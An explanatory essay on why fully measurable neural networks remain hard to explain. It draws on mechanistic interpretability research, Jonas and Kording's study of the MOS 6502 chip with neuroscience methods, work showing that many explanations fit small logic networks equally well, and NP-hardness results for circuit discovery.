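# Why trained neural networks are hard to understand even when every part can be measured

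## Complete access, simple parts and no full explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, nearly identical calculations. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and write chatbots' replies. Anyone who has the file containing a network can read every number in it, record every intermediate result while it runs, and change any of those numbers to see what happens. Yet nobody can fully explain how a large network gets from its input to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such explanations. Their progress matters to neuroscientists, who have spent decades trying to get the kind of access to brains that network researchers have had to networks from the beginning.

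### Units, weights and training

The smallest computing part of a network is the unit, also called a neuron after the nerve cells that inspired it. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed, simple function:

a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which is its value for that input. If a weight is positive, the total rises with the input. If it is negative, the total falls, and if it is near zero, the input has little effect on it. A common choice for f is max(0, s), which leaves a positive total s as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The bend at zero matters because if f were a straight line, any stack of units would reduce to one weighted sum.

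Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

Training sets the parameters. The training program starts from random values, runs the network on an example and uses a loss function to turn the mismatch between actual and desired output into a single number, L. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast L would change if that weight changed slightly. Every weight moves a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

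w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The program repeats this over many examples. People choose the network's layout, the data and the loss, but nobody chooses the individual weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers can therefore build a network without understanding the mechanisms that training produces, and they almost always do.

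The basic experiment on a trained network is ablation, in which a researcher switches off a part, often by holding a unit's activation at zero, and looks at how the output changes. The equivalent in an animal is a lesion.

### A network small enough to follow

Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, call it a classic example of a task that a network without hidden units cannot perform. It cannot because, for any weighted sum s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), which is w1 + w2 + 2b. Exclusive-or needs both values in the second pair to be above some threshold and both values in the first pair to be below it, which would make the second total larger.

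Two hidden units are enough to get round this:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, and the output subtracts it twice, which cancels h1's count of 2. Rumelhart and colleagues observe that a network with no hidden units could compute exclusive-or if it had a third input equal to 1 only when the first two are both 1, and h2 has the same values as that input in these four cases.

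This network has nine parameters (six for the hidden units and three for the output, whose bias is zero). A reader can now work out facts about it that are not in the table. Both hidden units depend only on the total x1 + x2. As the total goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it falls at the same rate. So inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 must give 1, and inputs of 3 and 1 must give −2. Ablating h2 would change the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leave the other three rows unchanged.

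*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) uses the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 8 layers and 60 million parameters, which is small by later standards. A person doing one multiplication a second, and using each parameter only once, would need almost two years to process a single photograph. After doing every step correctly, they would have the same answer that a computer gives in a fraction of a second, but no phrase like "counts how many inputs are on" to describe any of the intermediate numbers. Such phrases were available for the exclusive-or network because a person picked its weights with them in mind, but training doesn't supply them. Checking every possible input is also impractical, because a black-and-white picture of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations, compared with four for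 two on-off inputs.

Even networks with far fewer than a million weights are hard to understand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for anyone hoping to understand a network completely. One family of these networks reads a short sequence of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest.

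A network with 10 parameters does this for sequences of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. Its output follows a straight-line formula within each of six wedges of the plane of possible inputs. ARC's researchers checked the wedges one by one and derived an error rate from the weights that came very close to the measured one. For a network with 32 parameters and sequences of three numbers, they no longer considered a wedge-by-wedge check an adequate explanation. They reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and believe they more or less understand the result.

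ARC got stuck on a network with 432 parameters. It has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could tell from the weights that five of the units track running maxima, some of which leave out one number. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the same approach did not work on them. The small errors in each approximate interpretation also mattered more as the units became more complicated. The wedge-by-wedge method would not help, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, it would produce an explanation far longer than the list of weights.

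### The puzzle as Barrett, Morcos and Macke put it

Barrett and Morcos worked at DeepMind and Macke at the Technical University of Munich when they wrote their review, which asks what machine learning and neuroscience can borrow from each other. Barrett and colleagues begin from the observation that full access to deep networks has not made it easy to explain how and why they work. They are specific about what full access includes:

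- all activations, for every unit at once and on any input a researcher cares to try;
- all weights, which amount to a complete wiring diagram with the strength of each connection;
- exact ablation, and other precise changes to any part;
- gradients, meaning how the loss or an output responds to a tiny change in any parameter;
- the full training history, including every example the network has ever received and the rule that set its weights.

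Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Their recordings are sparse and noisy, and silencing one chosen nerve cell is technically hard. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes other practical differences in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A wiring map of a brain would still not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers can no longer study a nerve cell once the probe comes out or the animal dies, but two laboratories can study the same artificial unit years apart. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 by its number as a car detector. Olah was optimistic that with the weights and the formula for each unit, researchers have in principle everything they need to reason through the network. The exclusive-or example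 supports this for a network with nine parameters, but how far it holds in practice for larger networks is an open question.

With complete access, researchers also cannot blame missing data when they fail to explain a network. When a brain recording makes no sense, the cause may be input from an unrecorded region or a chemical signal that changed how the cells behaved. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that no such outside factor can fill the gaps in an explanation of an artificial network. If researchers have all the data and still cannot explain the behaviour, recording technology was not the only obstacle, and their methods of analysis may also be at fault.

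Barrett and colleagues argue that computation in brains should be even harder to understand than computation in artificial networks. Brains are much more complicated, and artificial networks remain only partly understood even though they have simpler parts and allow every experiment. This inference assumes that the obstacles are of the same kind in both cases. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use a similar comparison to urge neuroscientists to study learning and development instead. The 2018 review draws a more modest practical conclusion. Better tools for measuring neural circuits are "necessary, but not sufficient", and neuroscience will also need powerful data analysis and, eventually, quantitative theories.

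Three years earlier, in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) approached the same problem from neuroscience. They imagined that experiments had succeeded completely, so that researchers could measure the connections, activity and learning of whole circuits while an animal behaves, and asked how anyone would extract understanding from the data. They noted that researchers already had this kind of access to artificial networks but still lacked a meaningful understanding of them, as well as an agreed standard for what would count as one.

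Gao and Ganguli proposed a standard that comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which a person understands the equations of a theory when they can say something about the solutions without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without simulating every case numerically. By this standard, a perfect simulation of a brain, down to its ion channels, would not amount to understanding if running it were the only way to predict behaviour. Gao and Ganguli also wanted to know how little one could measure and still reach the same understanding, a question that only a fully measured system can settle. They were more cautious than Barrett and colleagues about extending findings to biology. They did not expect that understanding artificial networks would directly reveal how brains work, but hoped it would improve the questions and the experiments.

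In 2015 they could cite a few general results of the kind Feynman had in mind, for example on how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its depth. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gave a more direct one, a way to estimate the average output of a plain layered network without running it. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than one obtained by running the network on random samples. But the result covers only networks with random weights, before training has produced the structure that people want explained, and ARC expects extending it to trained networks to be much more difficult.

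### Four tests of understanding

Feeling that you understand a system is weak evidence that you do. Lindsay warns that it is easy to find stories in complicated systems, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who holds that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Researchers have proposed several firmer criteria for understanding, four of which apply equally well to a chip, an artificial network and a nervous system.

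An explanation of a network should help people predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict what a network will do "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve some other practical goal. Knowledge of the mechanism is essential because a copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Predictions can also succeed for the wrong reason. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. A program might use side effects such as headaches to predict how much the drug helps a patient, but treating the headaches with a painkiller would not change the benefit.

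Predicting the effect of an intervention is therefore a separate test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) count support for intervention as a key virtue of any mechanistic explanation, because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour also knows what to change to alter it. They doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and would judge a proposed division by the predictions and interventions it supports. Lindsay's procedure is to analyse the network, form a hypothesis, then design and run an experiment that could refute it. If the prediction fails, the analysis has produced only a narrative. Such experiments are easy to run in an artificial network, but nobody can run them exhaustively. The Transmitter reports that, in the worst case, the number of ablations needed for a complete account of a circuit grows exponentially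 with the number of units, and even 60 units have more than 10^18 subsets that one could switch off.

Another criterion is length, because a description no shorter than the network merely copies it. Lindsay accepts that some trained networks may have no satisfying account, but thinks it reasonable to expect a description more compact than a list of all weights and activations. ARC measures length in bits. Its account of the 10-parameter network takes about 40 bits, which it considers a plausible match for the amount of selection training had to do to find those weights. Under this rule, an explanation is complete when it leaves no more surprise than the amount of selection done in training. But a short description can still be hard to understand. Engineers have compressed image classifiers to roughly 100,000 parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording stress that nobody finds the compressed versions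 meaningfully readable.

The most demanding of the four is to rebuild the function by hand. Someone who knew how a network recognises cats or plays the board game Go could write down a working network without training it. Lillicrap and Kording say a useful language for describing networks would make this possible. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt one part of InceptionV1 by hand. They worked out from the weights how a group of its units detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial version themselves. They found that the two responded in approximately the same way to synthetic curves over a range of sizes and orientations.

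Comparing the networks' units, as well as their final answers, is important. ARC's researchers built a network by hand to find the second-largest of ten numbers, the same task as the 432-parameter trained network they could not explain. The handmade network has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. But the researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to anything in their own design, so they still cannot say how the trained network finds the answer.

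## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

When researchers cannot explain a trained network, it may be because no short explanation exists. A computer chip does have one, because its designers worked from an explanation that engineering students still learn. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore used standard neuroscience methods to analyse complete recordings of a 1970s chip's activity, then compared the results with its known design.

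The microprocessor study was modelled on a satirical essay, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagines the author's fellow cell biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time to see which removals stop the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory shows that some radios play without this object but need another one, made of graphite. The laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

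Lazebnik thought that a complete catalogue of a radio's parts, their connections and the effects of removing each one might help someone replace a burnt-out component. It would be of little use if several adjustable components were set wrongly, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show this. Yet a trained repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to the language engineers use. Their circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities, so an engineer can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device.

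### The chip and its known design

The MOS 6502, released in 1975, was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's game console used an almost identical version. A group called Visual6502 removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the wiring from the images. Their map has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. It is accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games, and the simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

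Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked joystick hardware. The recordings therefore show the chip starting the games up.

Engineers describe the chip at several levels. At the highest level, the chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder turns the instruction into control signals, and these signals activate the parts that the instruction needs. For an addition, the signals send numbers from the registers, which are small internal stores, to the arithmetic unit. This unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, including exclusive-or gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. No game appears in this description, because the same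 parts run every program.

### The wiring map and the lesions

Neuroscientists would like to have a connectome as good as this one. Jonas and Kording looked for structure in the part of it around three of the registers, using an algorithm they had developed for nervous systems. The algorithm sorts parts into types by their connections and the distances between them. One type contained transistors that store bits in time with the chip's clock, two others mostly contained inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and another contained transistors that control the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires.

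These groups correspond to something in the design. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the apparent cell types reflect where each transistor sits in the circuit. The sorting also doesn't reveal that the registers hold numbers, or that instructions determine what the chip does with them. Jonas and Kording still see value in wiring maps, which their simulation depended on, but they know of no algorithm that can infer the functions of the parts from such a map.

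For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

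Forcing any one of 186 transistors on stopped only one of the three games, but which transistors have this effect depends on which games the researchers tested. Suppose that, of the three, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame. Every transistor that matters for that instruction alone would then look like a "Donkey Kong transistor". If Space Invaders also used that instruction before its first frame, the same lesions would stop both games, although the chip would be unchanged. Jonas and Kording note that the transistors implement simple functions such as adding, and that the lesion results are unlikely to carry over to other games.

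The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are just as easy to misread. A lesion would have no effect on a transistor that is already on whenever it matters, or on one that the game first needs after the opening frame. The lesion results correctly show what each game needs in order to start, but it is a mistake to read them as descriptions of what the transistors do.

### Tuning curves and correlations

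Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by its tuning curve, which plots how often the cell fires against some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted every switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. They used Space Invaders, which had the most even spread of brightness values.

A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some were most active at one brightness level, and others had more complicated tuning curves. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If one stage is darker than another and the chip is also doing different work during it, any transistor involved in that work will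 appear tuned to a certain brightness.

They next took 64 transistors with close to average activity and recorded which of them switched at each moment in the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but the transistors did not act independently. Shuffling the data between transistors greatly changed how often many of them switched at once, which would not happen if they were independent. Researchers have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong collective activity in nerve cells, and often hope that it will tell them how the cells interact. In the chip, it arises from very simple interactions between switches. The pattern is therefore compatible with very different mechanisms, so finding it does little to show which one produced it.

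### Regions and the whole chip

An electrode in the brain often picks up the summed activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this signal by averaging the switching within small areas of the chip and smoothing the result over time. Each area had its own rhythms, and the signal's strength fell with frequency roughly according to a power law, as in brain recordings. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording found it very hard to believe that a processor was in such a state. They regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation and think they reveal little about how information flows through the chip.

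They also used these regional signals to estimate which part drives which. Granger causality, a standard method for this, compares two predictions of a signal Y:

- one from the past of Y alone;
- one from the past of Y and the past of another signal, X.

If the second prediction is better, researchers say that X "Granger-causes" Y. But X may help to predict Y only because something else drives both, so this result does not establish that X causes Y.

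Jonas and Kording applied a version of this test to five areas: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the status bits (which record facts about recent results) and the accumulator (a register for arithmetic). It correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong, it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Even the correct finding that the registers affect the accumulator doesn't show whether the chip is copying a number, adding it or comparing it.

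For their last analysis, they used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction summarises many signals by a few shared ones. The version they chose, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table X of transistor activity over time as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

X ≈ W·H

One of the smaller tables contains the time courses of the shared signals, and the other contains the weight of each signal in each transistor. Jonas and Kording chose six shared signals because that number gave the most interpretable result. They compared these six with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they already knew. Some of the six matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

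This was probably the most successful of the analyses, since the clock and the read-write signal are real and important. However, Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they had the list of 25. A biologist who found the same shared signals in an animal would have no such list. Lindsay warns that people who already know the answer can wrongly credit a method with finding it. Even with the list, Jonas and Kording learned almost nothing about how the chip processes information.

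### Whether a chip is a fair test

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study before it was published. According to the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some of the audience at a workshop said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

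One of Sejnowski's reasons was that a small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas brains evolved and keep rewiring themselves as they learn. A chip can run any program, but in a brain "the software is the hardware". *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, explains why this might matter. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate so that transistor designers need not think about games. We should therefore expect transistor activity to reveal little about a game. Learning doesn't keep the levels separate, because it adjusts the parts according to how well the whole system performs. The essay cites nerve cells that respond to a particular celebrity, and readable units in language models, as signs that learning ties parts more closely to things in the world.

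Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, suggest a more specific reason why tuning curves could be more informative in brains. A model without biological limits can often spread the same information across its units in many equivalent ways, so the response of any one unit may be arbitrary. But nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, and they have limited energy and space. Whittington and Dorrell argue that these limits rule out many of the equivalent arrangements, which makes the responses of single cells characteristic of particular algorithms.

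If this objection is right, the tuning result from the chip may not fully carry over to brains. The objection has less force against the other results because, however a system came about, a Granger causality test can show a shared influence as a direct one, and a power law can have many causes. Jonas and Kording also point out that a nerve cell may appear tuned to a quantity when it is only upstream or downstream of the calculation. The essay acknowledges that finding and steering such variables is still far from a thorough account of a brain or a language model.

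Critics have also objected that chips and brains respond differently to damage. Sejnowski says that brains have many circuits that can take over when others fail. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that a computer either runs or crashes, while losing nerve cells tends to change behaviour more subtly. He describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed cells in an area thought to be important for swimming in zebrafish larvae, and the larvae swam more often.

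Chips and brains differ less in their tolerance of damage than it may seem. About 45% of the chip's transistors could be disabled one at a time without stopping any of the games, although checking whether a game draws one frame is a crude test. Jonas and Kording also note that in small nervous systems, such as those of worms and flies, losing a single cell can have a marked effect. Backup circuits don't make lesions easier to interpret either. If either of two parts can do a job, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

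One remedy is to remove parts in many combinations. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does this in trained networks and divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to performance over all the orders in which the parts could be put back. For two interchangeable parts, single lesions give each a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each half of the credit. The Shapley value is a better measure of importance, but it still does not identify a part's function, because an adder and a clock could get the same score.

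Jonas and Kording agree with their critics that three games were too few. Because the data covered only the start-up phase of these few programs, many of the chip's operations may never have appeared in it. They also agree that better-chosen experiments could have taught them more. Lesions would be much more informative if a researcher could control which code the chip was running. For instance, if the chip only added numbers, a lesion that corrupted one digit of every sum would point to the part of the adder responsible for that digit.

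Kording went through the methods one by one in slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* His suggestions were:

- for lesions, run targeted instructions instead of a whole game, and choose the stimulation so that it affects only a few things;
- for tuning curves, run many programs and relate the activity to instructions;
- for dimensionality reduction, record far more data from far more varied states, and use methods that can capture nonlinear relationships;
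- for the wiring map, develop algorithms that look for a hierarchy of modules.

For correlations, local field potentials and Granger causality, his slide reads "No idea!"

Benster proposes a systematic version of the targeted approach. A researcher would vary the inputs to a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors to learn the logic gates, and then with small circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring map, the results could give the kind of account that engineers have. The plan seems plausible for a chip, but it relies on knowing where each module begins and ends. Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has this kind of hierarchy.

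Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches. They don't claim that every method would fail. Several respected methods gave results that looked much like brain data, and some of the obvious interpretations were false. This evidence supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show whether methods they didn't try would work, including the experiments they recommend.

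### Attempts at repair

Kording later returned to the chip to work on one of the steps he had not known how to improve. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, first established which transistors really affect which. They disturbed each distinctly behaving transistor in turn and compared the chip's activity with an undisturbed run over the next half-cycle of the clock. The effects depended on when they disturbed the transistor. One transistor, which can influence the clock circuitry, affected many others at one moment but very few at two earlier ones. Disturbing it at the same moment in each of the three games had similar effects, which fits the engineers' view that the transistors do the same work whatever the game.

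Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to recognise cause and effect from recordings of two transistors in an undisturbed chip. They trained it on Donkey Kong and tested it on other transistors. Their main score was average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the causal pairs above all the others. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so a random ranking would score around 0.01. Granger causality and plain correlation both scored 0.13 on average. The trained network scored 0.48 on Donkey Kong, and without further training it scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

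This large improvement shows that the recordings contained information the standard methods had missed. But training required many examples with known answers, which Wang and Kording could get only by disturbing transistors throughout the same chip. Researchers rarely have such examples for a brain. The result is also still a set of arrows between pairs of transistors, and it doesn't describe registers or addition. And because the tool is itself a trained network, Wang and Kording had to use an interpretability method to get some idea of what it had learned.

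Other researchers have kept the design of the experiment but replaced the chip. *System Identification of Neural Systems* tests a common way of choosing between models of the brain, which is to compare how well artificial networks reproduce recordings from nerve cells. The experiments use known artificial networks in place of the brain, so the right answer is available. The standard comparisons varied widely in how well they identified it.

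Lindsay would also rather test the tools of neuroscience on artificial networks than on a microprocessor, because their units are more like nerve cells and because they learn their tasks. But a trained network usually has no engineer's account of how it works to check the results against. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because finding an unexpected mechanism that new experiments then confirm is a harder test of a method than recovering a familiar design.

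## Tiny logic networks with many explanations that fit equally well

If a trained network is small enough, researchers can list every possible explanation of a given kind and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using small layered networks trained on logic functions such as exclusive-or. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one explanation.

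### Two search strategies

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Nobody can try every algorithm in every part of a large network, so researchers usually settle on one before looking for the other.

In the strategy Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", a researcher first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network that still gives the network's output when everything else is switched off. The researcher then gives each unit in the circuit a meaning, which in a logic network can be a gate such as AND or OR. An explanation passed only if the circuit matched the network on every input and the gates fit the units' activations.

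"What-then-where" starts from an algorithm, such as "at least one input is on, but not both". The researcher looks for groups of units that correspond to the algorithm's intermediate values, such as "both are on", and tests the match by swapping activations between runs. If the network is processing the inputs 0 and 1 and the researcher replaces the activations of the "both are on" group with those from a run on 1 and 1, the output should change from 1 to 0 according to the algorithm. A proposed match passes if the network's output agrees with the algorithm after every such swap.

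Neither strategy led to a single explanation. In one small network trained on exclusive-or, one strategy found 85 circuits that gave the right output on all four inputs. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as logic gates that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. With the other strategy, more than one algorithm matched the network, and the same algorithm could match it in many places. One search found 159 placements that matched perfectly.

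### How the explanations multiply

A network with four hidden units is enough to show how this happens. Two of them are h1 and h2 from the hand-worked exclusive-or network, and the other two are:

p = max(0, x1 − x2)

q = max(0, x2 − x1)

The network outputs 1 if h1 − 2·h2 + p + q is greater than one half, and otherwise 0.

| x1 | x2 | h1 − 2·h2 | p + q | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
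| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units h1 and h2 compute exclusive-or as "at least one, but not both", while p and q compute it as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Either pair is enough on its own, and four larger subsets also work, so 6 of the 16 subsets of hidden units are circuits for exclusive-or. Ablating one unit at a time would not reveal this. Only removing h2 changes any of the four outputs, so h2 looks like the one unit that matters, although p and q can compute exclusive-or without it.

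Individual units can also have several interpretations. The activations of h1 on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", h1 is an OR gate, but with a threshold of 1.5 it is an AND gate. Swapping "true" and "false" gives two more gates. When several units in a circuit each have a few interpretations, the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Whether there has to be only one

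Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses to finding many explanations that fit equally well. If understanding requires a unique explanation, researchers need stricter criteria. Otherwise, they can accept several, provided each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Neuroscientists face the same choice, because many different settings of a crab nerve circuit produce the same rhythm.

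One possible stricter criterion for the four-unit network is that an explanation must also match the network's output on inputs other than 0 and 1. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, the whole network outputs 1, as does the pair h1 and h2, but p and q give 0. For inputs of 2 and 0, the network also outputs 1, and p and q match it but h1 and h2 do not. This test rejects both pairs. The remaining explanation is that both calculations run side by side and the output adds them up, which is correct but needs all four units. In a large network, a criterion strict enough to leave only one explanation might similarly leave one that is too long to be useful.

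Accepting several explanations works as long as they agree on what someone wants to know. Both pairs correctly predict the output for the four ordinary inputs. But if someone tried to stop the network from computing exclusive-or by switching off only the pair in their own explanation, the other pair would still compute it. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still be a poor guide to changing it, so the pragmatic response has to specify the interventions whose effects an explanation must predict.

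### The cost of looking

Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively because their networks were tiny. A set of n units has 2^n subsets, so each additional unit doubles the number to check. The times below assume that a computer checks a billion subsets a second.

| Units | Subsets | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 1 second |
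| 50 | about 10^15 | about 13 days |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map. The number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of places on the map, but a standard algorithm finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of places. To show that finding circuits is hard, one has to rule out clever methods as well as exhaustive ones.

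Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by comparing it with other problems. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

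Ramaswamy applied these ideas to experiments on animals. He imagined an experimenter who knows the full wiring of a nervous system, can stimulate or silence any set of nerve cells while recording all of them, and can see whether a behaviour occurs. He posed six questions about which sets of cells are sufficient or necessary for the behaviour, such as what the smallest sufficient set is. For each question, he showed how to turn an NP-complete problem into a nerve circuit, so a quick way to answer the question would also solve the original problem quickly. The result holds even if the experimenter has an exact simulation of the circuit.

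### Finding circuits in artificial networks

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved similar results for ordinary layered networks. They studied two questions about a network and a number u:

- Is there a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the network on one particular input?
- Is there a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output on every possible input?

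Both problems are NP-hard. One of the proofs uses the clique problem, which means deciding whether a group of people contains k who all know one another. For any group, Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units exactly when the group contains k mutual acquaintances. When k is 4, the circuit has 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 units. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

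Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions that interpretability researchers ask. The table shows how hard some of them are when the answer only has to hold for particular, known inputs. The last column shows whether a fast method could get close to the best answer, in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

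| What the researcher wants | Difficulty | Close answers |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that is sufficient without the rest | NP-complete | Ruled out |
| A small set of units whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | Ruled out |
| A small set of units that carries another run's output over when their activations are copied from it | NP-complete | Ruled out |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | Ruled out |
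| A guarantee that no small ablation within a chosen group changes the output | As hard as an NP-complete problem | Not known |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one unit it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Not needed |

Counting the small sufficient circuits is also hard. This matters for the question Méloux and colleagues asked, because a researcher could use the count to judge how far from unique the circuit they found might be.

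If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a complexity class above NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because it means searching all the inputs for one on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes tests on a dataset but doesn't match the network elsewhere. Such illusions can also arise simply because the tests leave out some inputs. The four-unit network has only 16 subsets to search, which takes almost no time, yet both pairs pass on the four ordinary inputs and fail on others.

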